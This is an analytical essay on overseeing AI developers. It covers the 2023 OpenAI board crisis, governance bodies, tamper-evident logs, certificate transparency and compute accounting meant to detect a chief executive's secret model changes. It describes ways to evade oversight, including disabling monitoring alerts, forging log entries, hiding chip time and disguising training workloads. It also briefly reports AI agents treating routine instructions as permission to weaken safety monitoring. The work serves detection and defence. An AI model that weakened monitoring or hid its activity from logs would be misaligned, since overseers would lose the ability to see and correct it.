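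The directors got most of their information about the chief executive, Sam Altman, from two of his senior colleagues. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for roughly a year. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. In testimony published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

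On Thursday 16 November 2023 the board voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. It told Altman at noon the next day. Its public statement gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and offered no examples. Murati had less than a day to prepare, and she warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his seat on the board and resigned within hours.

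The directors remained reluctant to explain their decision even to their own executives. At one meeting, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and others said the executive team would quit unless the directors explained it or resigned within 30 minutes. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned.

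Altman and the board reached an agreement on Tuesday. He returned as chief executive under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Taylor was to handle an investigation into the dismissal.

Microsoft had a say in who would supervise Altman. He texted Nadella to ask whether a particular candidate would be acceptable, and Nadella answered "No". Microsoft's chief technology officer gave another a "strong strong no". GeekWire calls this something close to a shadow veto. But Microsoft's president thought Summers too risky, and Summers joined anyway. Nadella later testified that the company's names were only suggestions, and only one of the 14 people it proposed eventually joined the board, according to Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge.

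### Did the staff correct a mistake?

On one reading, employees reversed a decision that the directors had handled badly and would not defend. Sutskever later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had not checked some of the memo's claims with the people they concerned, including one that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour, and he said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. The directors also had not prepared their largest investor or given their interim chief executive time to plan. When executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, by Sutskever's account, that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Few employees would follow a board that seemed willing to let the company end without telling them why.

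The other reading is that the board, which alone had authority over Altman, lost because of employees' financial interests and loyalty. A collapse would have made their shares nearly worthless, and a planned sale would soon have let them turn some into cash. Microsoft's offer made it much safer for them to threaten to leave, because they could keep their jobs, their colleagues and their leader. Microsoft estimated that hiring the team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. The signatories were also poorly placed to judge the accusations, because Sutskever had shown the memo to nobody at the company before sending it, except probably Murati.

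Neither account fully explains why Sutskever changed sides. He owned about $4 billion of OpenAI shares at the time, according to the newsletter Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit*, but testified that he was not worried about losing them. He also said that destroying the company would definitely not have served its mission. Someone who believed Altman should go could still have signed the letter, because by then the alternative seemed to be losing OpenAI altogether. A threat to leave can therefore win over people who agree with the board.

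The 2026 trial added to the evidence against Altman. Murati testified that he had told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Former directors described how he had resisted their oversight. Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But those claims concerned the company's turn towards profit, so the verdict did not decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

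OpenAI's directors seem to have had serious reasons for concern but a poor plan for acting on them. The staff letter is good evidence of what employees wanted, but few of them had seen Altman's dealings with the board, so it is weak evidence about whether he had been candid.

Employees can therefore protect a leader as well as restrain one. At OpenAI, two senior colleagues gave the directors the information they needed to act, and then the workforce forced them to reverse their decision. Automation would weaken both effects. A board could dismiss the head of a highly automated AI developer without fearing a mass resignation, but it would get less information from employees beforehand. It would also need somebody to cut off the former executive's access to the AI systems, because the dismissal might change very little if those systems still followed that person's instructions.

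### What the oversight bodies can do now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed another restructuring, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities, and they objected. In October 2025 they accepted a revised plan, with conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public mission, and the nonprofit kept control of it through a special class of shares.

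Anthropic instead has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. It announced the trust in 2023.

| Body | What it can do without the chief executive's agreement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Appoint and remove the company's directors; block a sale of the company or a change to its mission |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Require safety measures; halt the release of a model |
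| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove some directors, eventually a majority |

OpenAI's nonprofit board can dismiss a chief executive indirectly, by replacing any company directors who refuse to do it. This may be hard, because most of the same people can sit on both boards. The Delaware Department of Justice required only two nonprofit directors to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, so it does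 little to rebut Weissman's claim.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, called these two provisions "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

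The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to join the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Such access would have helped little at Enron, where the directors received a list with two deals missing. If executives did not tell the company's board about a model, Kolter would not learn of it through this access either.

A less noticed term of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge, where the nonprofit needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could use this right to have its own experts examine a model or to question engineers without their managers, if its directors were willing to insist.

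The committee's power over internal deployment is less clear. The agreement mentions halting the "release" of models, but a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it. To stop a model from doing research inside OpenAI, the committee would probably have to rely on its broader right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. That right could cover internal use, but an executive could dispute this.

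California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in its own powers. The state can hire experts to study such a change at OpenAI's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet state officials every quarter, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone, so a chief executive who came to regret it could not withdraw. But these powers mostly protect the company's structure. An executive could secretly alter a model without changing the mission or selling the company, so the notice requirement would not apply.

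The design that Anthropic published in 2023 gives its Trust no direct power to halt a release. The Trust's members would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen. Members choose their own successors, which makes it harder for an executive to fill the Trust with friends. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent. A chief executive would need investors' help to escape the Trust's oversight this way, much as Altman benefited from Microsoft's help in 2023.

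## Tamper-evident logs of internal AI activity

Enron's audit committee reviewed a list that left out two deals, and Volkswagen's staff deleted thousands of documents shortly before the company confessed. A tamper-evident log would help expose such deletions, although it could not prevent them. It would not help with the missing deals, because tamper evidence does not provide completeness, the property that a record contains everything it should.

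Two industries show how much the completeness of a log matters. Public logs of websites' security certificates leave out very little, because browsers reject certificates that are not in them. American financial firms were legally required to keep their employees' business messages, but many employees moved their conversations to WhatsApp, which left gaps in the firms' records.

### What the log would record

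Take again the chief executive who wants the next model to favour his interests secretly. A useful log would let an investigator reconstruct that order months later. It might contain entries like these:

| What the log records | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Identifiers for the model that did the work and the model it changed |
| Source of the instruction | The chief executive's account, through two AI agents |
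| Permissions | Two days' access to the post-training data |
| Actions | Replaced 4,000 training examples and started a training run |
| Compute | 512 chips for nine hours |
| Changes to monitoring | Turned off an alert for edits to training data |

At a highly automated AI developer, most instructions would come from other AI systems. The log therefore has to link each instruction to the person who started the chain of instructions, or it will show only that, for example, one agent asked another to edit a file. Changes to monitoring need their own entries because someone who wants to hide an action often has to disable some of the monitoring first.

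*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small working prototype. Each log entry has a time, a unique number, a description, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An auditor can list every recorded event for one model between two dates, or every decision to approve a model for a particular use.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a whole AI model. The same input always gives the same hash, but even the slightest change gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who keeps only a file's hash can therefore check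 years later whether the file has changed.

A hash chain links the entries of a log:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and the two vertical bars mean that the computer joins the two pieces end to end before hashing them. Each hash therefore depends on the new entry and on the hash before it. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0, and the first three steps are:

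- h_1 = H(h_0 || e_1)
- h_2 = H(h_1 || e_2)
- h_3 = H(h_2 || e_3)

Suppose e_2 records that the chief executive gave an agent access to the post-training data, and someone later rewrites the entry to describe routine maintenance. The new text no longer produces h_2. If the forger replaces h_2 as well, h_3 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting the entry causes the same problem. The forger can recompute every later hash, but the final hash will then differ from any copy of the original that others have saved.

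Haber and Stornetta introduced this kind of chain to date documents (*NovaFabric*, 2026). Schneier and Kelsey later used a related method to protect log entries written before an attacker takes over a computer. But a dishonest executive may control the log from its first entry, leaving no earlier entries to protect.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check. To prove that the chain contains an early entry, the company has to supply everything logged after that entry so that an auditor can recompute the final hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

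If a log has eight entries, the company hashes each one to get H1 to H8. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives H12, H34, H56 and H78. Repeating this gives H1234 and H5678, and repeating it once more gives a single hash called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

An auditor who has entry 3 and the root can check that the log contains the entry with only three more hashes:

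| The company supplies | The auditor computes |
|---|---|
| H4 | H3 from the entry itself, then H34 = H(H3 \|\| H4) |
| H12 | H1234 = H(H12 \|\| H34) |
| H5678 | The root = H(H1234 \|\| H5678) |

If the result matches the root, entry 3 is in the log. The auditor has not had to read any other entry.

Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries (2^3) needs three hashes, and a log of about a billion (2^30) needs 30. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for the larger log is 960 bytes. With a hash chain, the same proof for an entry halfway along would take about 17 gigabytes, even if the chain linked hashes of the entries instead of the entries themselves. Working systems need somewhat more than the minimum. According to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such a log for the actions of AI agents, Crosby and Wallach's design needed 3 kilobytes for a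 log of 80 million events.

The auditor also has to check that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Suppose yesterday's log had four entries, so that its root was H1234, and today's has eight. The company supplies H5678, the hash of the new entries, and the auditor combines it with yesterday's root, which should produce today's root. If somebody changed entry 2 overnight, no hash the company supplies will produce today's root.

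This is called a consistency proof, and it takes a few more hashes when the older log's length is not a power of two. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives an example in which a log grows from three entries to seven and the proof takes four hashes. By its formula, a proof for a log of 2^30 entries never takes more than 31 hashes.

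### Why outsiders must hold the root

A company that keeps the root of its log's hash tree to itself can change an entry, rebuild the tree within minutes and present a new root that matches the altered log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises this problem with CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud logging service. CloudTrail's integrity checks rely on Amazon as the operator, so they fail if Amazon is a party to a dispute. An AI developer that ran its own log would have the same problem.

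The company therefore has to send each new root promptly to somebody it does not control. If it sends one every hour, an executive has at most an hour to rewrite an entry undetected, compared with three months if it sends one with each quarterly report. The company can easily send roots hourly, since each is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the entries.

A company could also keep two logs, each with valid proofs, and show a regulator one that omits the altered training run while showing its own engineers the true one. Laurie and colleagues concede that their auditing method can fail if a log's operator shows different versions to different people.

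Outside organisations called witnesses can remedy this. Each witness receives every new root, checks that it extends the last one it signed, and then signs it. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that nobody has rewritten a log, but several are needed to catch a company that keeps two versions of it. With several witnesses, auditors accept a root only if enough of them have signed it, and an honest witness will not sign both versions.

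Some witnesses may be dishonest too. The following reasoning, based on a post on the mailing list of Sigsum, a public-log project, implies that more than two-thirds of them must be honest. Suppose two of nine witnesses will sign anything the company asks. The company gets both to sign each version and divides the seven honest witnesses between the two versions. One version can then collect six signatures, but the other collects only five, so the deception fails if auditors require six. With three dishonest witnesses, both versions could reach six. Requiring seven would not help, because those three could block the log by refusing to sign.

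Witnesses should also be independent of one another. The network that transparency.dev describes had 15 devices with custodians around the world, but a single team was behind all of them. An AI developer's witnesses could include universities, regulators in different countries and rival companies, none of which would see any secrets. But witnesses do not read the entries, so they cannot tell whether an entry is false or missing.

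### How browsers made certificate logs nearly complete

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browsers trust many authorities, and a careless one can issue a certificate for a site whose owner has never dealt with it. The owner might never find out.

Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs built on Merkle trees. agwa.name's *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* describes the process. Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority submits its details to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, which the authority embeds in the certificate. If a certificate has too few receipts, the browser shows an error page instead of the website.

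Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs receipts from two logs, and a longer-lasting one needs three. No single operator may run all of those logs. A certificate authority that issues an unlogged certificate does not break Chrome's rules, but the certificate will not work in Chrome. The authority therefore has a commercial reason to log every certificate it sells for public websites.

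The logs proved useful well before they were complete. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec, a major certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and admitted to 23 unauthorised test certificates covering five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more with a few minutes' work in the public logs. Symantec then looked again and found another 164 certificates for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

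The logs showed that Symantec's count was wrong but not by how much, because certificate authorities did not yet have to log most ordinary certificates. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. Sleevi thought that earlier logging might have exposed the problem sooner.

In January 2017 a post on a public forum reported more suspicious Symantec certificates. The investigation found Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about their security weaknesses. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a timetable for Chrome to stop accepting certificates from Symantec's old systems, ending in October 2018. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, another certificate authority.

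Google could act without Symantec's consent or a court order because it controlled the browser. It also had its own reason to search the logs, since one of the false certificates was in its name. Even so, three years passed between the first discovery and the final cut-off date.

The system still has gaps. Chrome stops enforcing the rule if it cannot update its list of approved logs for 70 days, and administrators can exempt some company computers. DigiCert says that until June 2026, some customers asked it to leave their public certificates out of the logs to keep domain names private. It then began logging all public certificates and told customers who wanted privacy to use certificates meant for private networks.

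Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a newer design in which an authority cannot issue a certificate without logging it, because the certificate is itself a proof that an entry is in a public tree. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard from the IETF, adds signatures from outside parties that have checked the log. Google plans to open the system to more authorities in the third quarter of 2027.

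### Messages that never reached the record

US law requires brokers and investment advisers to keep their business communications, but many of their employees discussed business over WhatsApp and personal text messages, which the firms did not archive.

Finance Magnates names these as the main channels in the cases that followed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) reports that the SEC charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties between December 2021 and late 2024. By April 2026 the SEC put the total since fiscal year 2022 at 95 actions and $2.3 billion, or about $24 million per action. Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* puts the combined penalties from the SEC and the derivatives regulator at nearly $3.6 billion.

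InvestmentNews' *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties* reports that 12 firms admitted senior managers were among those using private messages, and that the SEC said the missing records had hindered its investigations. One of the 12 had reported itself and paid nothing. BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* describes another group of 12, in which a firm that reported itself paid $600,000 and the others generally paid between $4 million and $12 million.

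The SEC's new leadership has since disowned these cases. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* quotes the agency as calling them, along with some others, a "misallocation of Commission resources" that identified no direct harm to investors. The criticism has some force because many of the messages may have been harmless, but it is hard to show what harm a missing message concealed. The SEC has refused to reopen the earlier settlements, according to Holland & Knight (2025), but a firm deciding today how strictly to police its employees' phones has less to fear from the SEC than in 2024.

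Google's deleted chats raised the same problem in court. Its internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees chose to keep them, and Google left that choice to employees even after it had a duty to preserve evidence. In 2023 Judge James Donato, who heard the games company Epic's antitrust case against Google, found that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve chats and had intended to keep them from being used in the litigation. He told the jury it could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found for Epic.

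Two other judges criticised Google but did not punish it for the missing chats, which neither needed to decide their cases. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, ruling against Google over its search business, wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, ruling against it over advertising technology, said its disregard for the rules of evidence might well deserve sanctions.

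An executive at an AI company could avoid an archive of staff messages by making plans on a private phone. But to change a model, somebody has to instruct an AI system, which then has to read data and use chips, and software can record those steps without relying on anyone's cooperation. A log of AI activity could therefore miss less than a message archive, provided that the work runs on machines the log covers. Checking this condition would mean comparing the log with the company's chips and power use.

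### Proposals for AI developers

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) recommends that AI companies track how staff and AI systems use internal models, flag unusual access, and automatically lock out anyone who breaks the rules. An oversight board would review usage daily and regularly audit permissions. The company would keep thorough records, which outside experts or resident inspectors could examine.

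Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that auditors who report to the board test whether the logging system captures the interactions it should. Logging systems change more slowly than AI models, so the findings would stay valid for longer than those from a test of one model. Ordinary IT auditors could also do much of the work. These audits would catch careless leaders, but an evasive chief executive might steer the auditors away from the machines that matter, and the OpenAI directors' experience suggests that a board may struggle to discover this.

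*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers report at least every 90 days. One of the four disclosures it considers most important is the share of changes to the training process that a human expert has reviewed. The paper accepts that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, but argues that companies have little incentive to mislead because the reports create a written record. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations even though those also created a written record. A sealed log would make the reports easier to check. If a company reported that experts had reviewed 90% of changes, an auditor could check the figure by counting log entries.

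Several technical prototypes are designed to make the records themselves tamper-evident. *NovaFabric* packages the full record of an AI agent's session with an independent timestamp, so that an investigator can replay it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a system that saves a durable receipt for each decision about whether a request complies with a company's policy. That system keeps its evidence locally, so the operator could still rewrite the record unless an outside party held the root.

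### What could refuse unlogged work

Certificate logs are nearly complete because browsers, which certificate authorities don't control, reject certificates that aren't logged. AI companies have no obvious equivalent to this outside check, but there are a few candidates.

The software that assigns work to chips could require receipts from two outside logs before starting a job. This would work well against careless leaders, but the company's administrators run that software, and an executive could order them, or an AI system, to make an exception. The requirement would be much harder to remove if a cloud provider enforced it on rented chips, or if the chip's manufacturer built it into the hardware. A cloud provider might still hesitate to cut off one of its largest customers.

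A company could also encrypt the model and give an outsider part of the key. The company could then load the model only after logging the reason. However, an executive who obtained one unencrypted copy would no longer need the key.

Buyers could also enforce logging, as browsers do. A government department might refuse any model without an unbroken logged history from its training data to the finished product. *NovaFabric* cites an existing system, Atlas, that combines secure hardware with public logs to trace how a model was made. This requirement would make it harder to sell the armed forces a model with a hidden loyalty, but it would not affect a model that the company never sells.

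Courts could penalize unlogged work after the fact by presuming it was improper, as Judge Donato allowed the jury to presume about Google's chats. That would give the company a reason to log everything, but the presumption would apply only if someone discovered the unlogged work and brought a case.

Each of these arrangements needs a rule for what happens when the log fails. Chrome eventually stops enforcing its logging requirement if it cannot get updates, because otherwise a technical fault could block much of the web. An AI company with thousands of chips idled by a log failure would also want an override, and an executive trying to avoid being logged would use it. Several independent logs would reduce the need for an override, and the system could immediately report each use of it to outsiders.

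### Objections and replies

Companies are most likely to object that a detailed log would expose trade secrets, such as which training methods worked and what they planned to build. But outsiders can hold the root without learning any of this, and a proof for one entry does not reveal the others. An inspector can request an entry by its number, and the company has to produce it or admit that it cannot. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting auditors read sensitive material only in a controlled environment, with limits on time and volume. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties. They concede that a company could still be embarrassed if a regulator found poor practices, but that is a weak reason to deny the regulator access.

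Logs also record people's actions. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) warns that signed entries create privacy and coercion risks, and suggests letting people sign under pseudonyms. Hashing a name offers little protection by itself, because anyone with a staff list can hash every name and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each name before hashing prevents this. The company would still have to stop managers from searching the log for an employee who had copied evidence for a regulator. It could limit this problem by recording AI systems' actions in full but people's actions only when they give instructions, change permissions or alter monitoring.

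The volume of log entries should be manageable. If 100,000 AI agents each took one recordable action every ten seconds, they would produce 864 million entries a day and fill a billion-entry log in about 30 hours. At two kilobytes per entry, that is 1.7 terabytes a day, which fits on one hard drive. Complete transcripts would take much more space. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proposes small, fixed-size evidence items that can be anchored in an outside log. If the company later deleted the original record, the hash would show that it was missing but would not reveal its contents, so the rules would have to treat the loss itself as a violation.

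False entries are a more serious problem. A hash can't show whether an entry was true when it was written, so an executive could have the altered training data logged as a routine update. It helps if software writes the entries automatically and includes hashes of the actual data and the resulting model. An investigator who later obtained the files could then confirm that they were the ones used and see what they contained. The executive would also have to commit to an explanation when the entry was made. A fixed record of each software change would have made it harder for Volkswagen's engineers to offer regulators a new explanation whenever the old one failed.

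Even an accurate log is useless if nobody reads it. Website owners check certificate logs because a false entry in their name threatens them directly, and they can recognise it immediately. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes how Chrome's security engineers also take turns watching the logs themselves and aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. Nobody outside an AI company would recognise a suspicious training run as easily as a website owner recognises a false entry.

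Random checks would almost certainly miss the secret change too. If 100 entries out of a billion concerned it, an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing any of them. The inspector would do better to read every entry of a few rare and important kinds, such as changes to post-training data, new permissions for senior executives and disabled alerts. AI systems could read the rest. If the company had trained those systems, the executive might have made them loyal too, so an outside inspector would do better to use a model from another developer.

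## Unrecorded computing and AI systems left out of the logs

An inspector can read every entry in a log and still miss an AI system that has no entries. A shadow deployment is an AI system running inside a company outside the records or monitoring that overseers rely on. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outsiders rarely see internal models, so regulators cannot work out for themselves which ones exist. But every model needs chips, and an outsider may be able to trace the chips, the money spent on them, or the electricity they use.

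### Missing models, channels and computing power

A company's records can miss work in three ways. The company may never register a version of a model, people or AI agents may use a registered model through a channel that nobody logs, or the accounts of computing power (compute) may leave out some chips or hours.

Versions can easily go unregistered because companies change internal models all the time. Kwon and Casper note that a public model has distinct releases, partly because customers want it to stay stable, whereas a company can keep retraining an internal one. It may not be obvious when an altered model becomes a new one that somebody should register. A researcher might adjust a model for one experiment and share it with colleagues, who assume it is already on the list. An executive could also leave a version off deliberately, and nobody could tell from the list whether the omission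 was an accident.

Unlogged channels can start as ordinary faults. Engineers may launch an internal tool before connecting it to the log, or a software update may stop the log from covering one group of servers. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A leader who wanted to evade oversight could exploit such a gap just by delaying its repair.

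Compute can be missing from the logs because a company buys another firm's servers and forgets to add them to its inventory, because jobs crash before the software records them, or because someone wants to use the chips secretly. Missing compute is an outsider's best clue to unregistered models and unlogged channels, because both use chip time that the logs don't account for. Outsiders lose this clue if the company records the hidden work as part of another job, since the totals will then match.

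### Reconciling chips, electricity and jobs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how a verifier could use compute accounting to look for undeclared work. The verifier measures how much computing took place and checks how much of it the declared work accounts for. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of it, no large secret project can have run on those machines. The paper is about treaties between rival states, but the same method works for a single company.

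The outsider would compare three kinds of record:

- Purchase records, rental contracts and a physical count give the number of chips.
- Electricity meters on the equipment that feeds each server indicate when the chips were active.
- The company's log gives the number of chips that each job used, and for how long.

The usual unit is the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour, which is also how the industry bills its customers. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and its log fails to explain 5% of a 30-day month:

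| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours available | 100,000 × 24 × 30 | 72 million |
| Chip-hours unexplained | 5% of 72 million | 3.6 million |
| Operations this could hide | 3.6 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 40% | about 5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The last row assumes that each chip can perform 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second at full speed and achieves 40% of that. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. One month of the unexplained computing is about a twentieth of that amount, so a company hiding 5% of its chip time would need about 19 months to train such a model from scratch.

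Running an existing model takes much less computing than training a new one. The missing 3.6 million chip-hours equal 5,000 chips running continuously for the whole month. Even if each AI agent needed its own chip, that would be enough to run 5,000 hidden agents.

Altering a model may take even less computing. In the sample log entries described earlier, the chief executive's secret change to the next model used 512 chips for nine hours, or 4,608 chip-hours. That is 0.006% of the month's total, and the unexplained 5% could include about 780 such runs. Compute accounting could therefore help to rule out a large secret project, but it would almost certainly miss a change like this one.

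### Why small gaps are ambiguous

A 5% gap could be innocent, because chips stand idle while they wait for data, repairs or the next job, and a company may not log that time. The outsider has to decide how much idle time to accept. An evasive leader can hide work within a generous allowance, but honest companies will keep failing the check if the allowance is too strict.

Honest jobs also run at very different speeds. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's useful output can range from below 1% to about 90% of its theoretical maximum, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. One of their methods assumes that declared jobs ran efficiently and treats any time left over as unexplained. For example, a company that openly used all its chips at 38% of the theoretical maximum would log the same number of operations as one that ran at 40% and hid 5% of its chip time. The weather also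 affects speed, which varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day when Meta trained its Llama 3 model.

The pattern of a gap in the computing records may be more informative than its size. Idle time and crashed jobs should be scattered across the company's machines, so a gap that recurs on the same servers every month is a reason to inspect them in person, though an inspector would need the right to do so.

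### How much a power meter can rule out

Electricity readings alone may not reveal unrecorded computing, because the energy used per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured it on NVIDIA's A100 chip and found that it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. Most of the difference came from the format in which the chip stored its numbers. An idle chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing.

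Suppose the company declares C operations, and the verifier can confirm their number format. The verifier has no reason to object unless the meter reading is higher than an honest run could have produced. If the declared work really used less energy than that maximum, the difference could have powered hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × C + E) / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might use, r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation might use, and E is the uncertainty about energy spent on everything else, such as idle chips and cooling. For 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, the measured values of r_high, r_low and r_hidden were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, respectively. Ignoring E, each declared operation can conceal about two hidden ones, because (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 is 2.1.

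Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. In the worst case, a machine declares 42% of its capacity, and the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work in the remaining 58% of the time might use a simpler format that runs twice as fast.

This is a cautious upper limit, which assumes that everything goes as well as possible for the cheat at once. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed hid at least 0.41 of capacity. With the strictest extra checks, including the verifier's right to re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 0.059. If that figure held for the 100,000 chips in the example, a cheat could still hide about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a month, three times as much as the 5% gap.

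### Checking the work itself

Other proposals would check what the chips were computing as well as how much. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model held in their memory. The company would keep enough information about each training run for an inspector to check that the declared run produced those snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of chips.

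Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a verifier could check a data centre's work by re-running samples of it. The data centre would keep a register of its chips' activity, and the verifier would repeat parts of that activity in a facility that both sides trusted. The data centre would then show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a violation. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because the supply chain is narrow. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. That review compares a chip registry to the accounts that governments keep of nuclear material. It describes the most technically ambitious way of monitoring chips as building in meters that count their operations directly.

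Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of development. Researchers have since tested some of the simpler ones. An AI chip has its own sensors, but the company's software reads them, so the company could forge the readings. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they could tell with 97% accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI. They then disguised training in four ways. Their improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even though it had not been trained on the one being tested. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule for that disguise raised the figure to at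 least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a company that used them would need more chips or more time.

A detector of this kind has to learn what forbidden work looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work and flagged anything that differed from it. The method flagged at least 99.9% of recordings of hidden training. In continuous use, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

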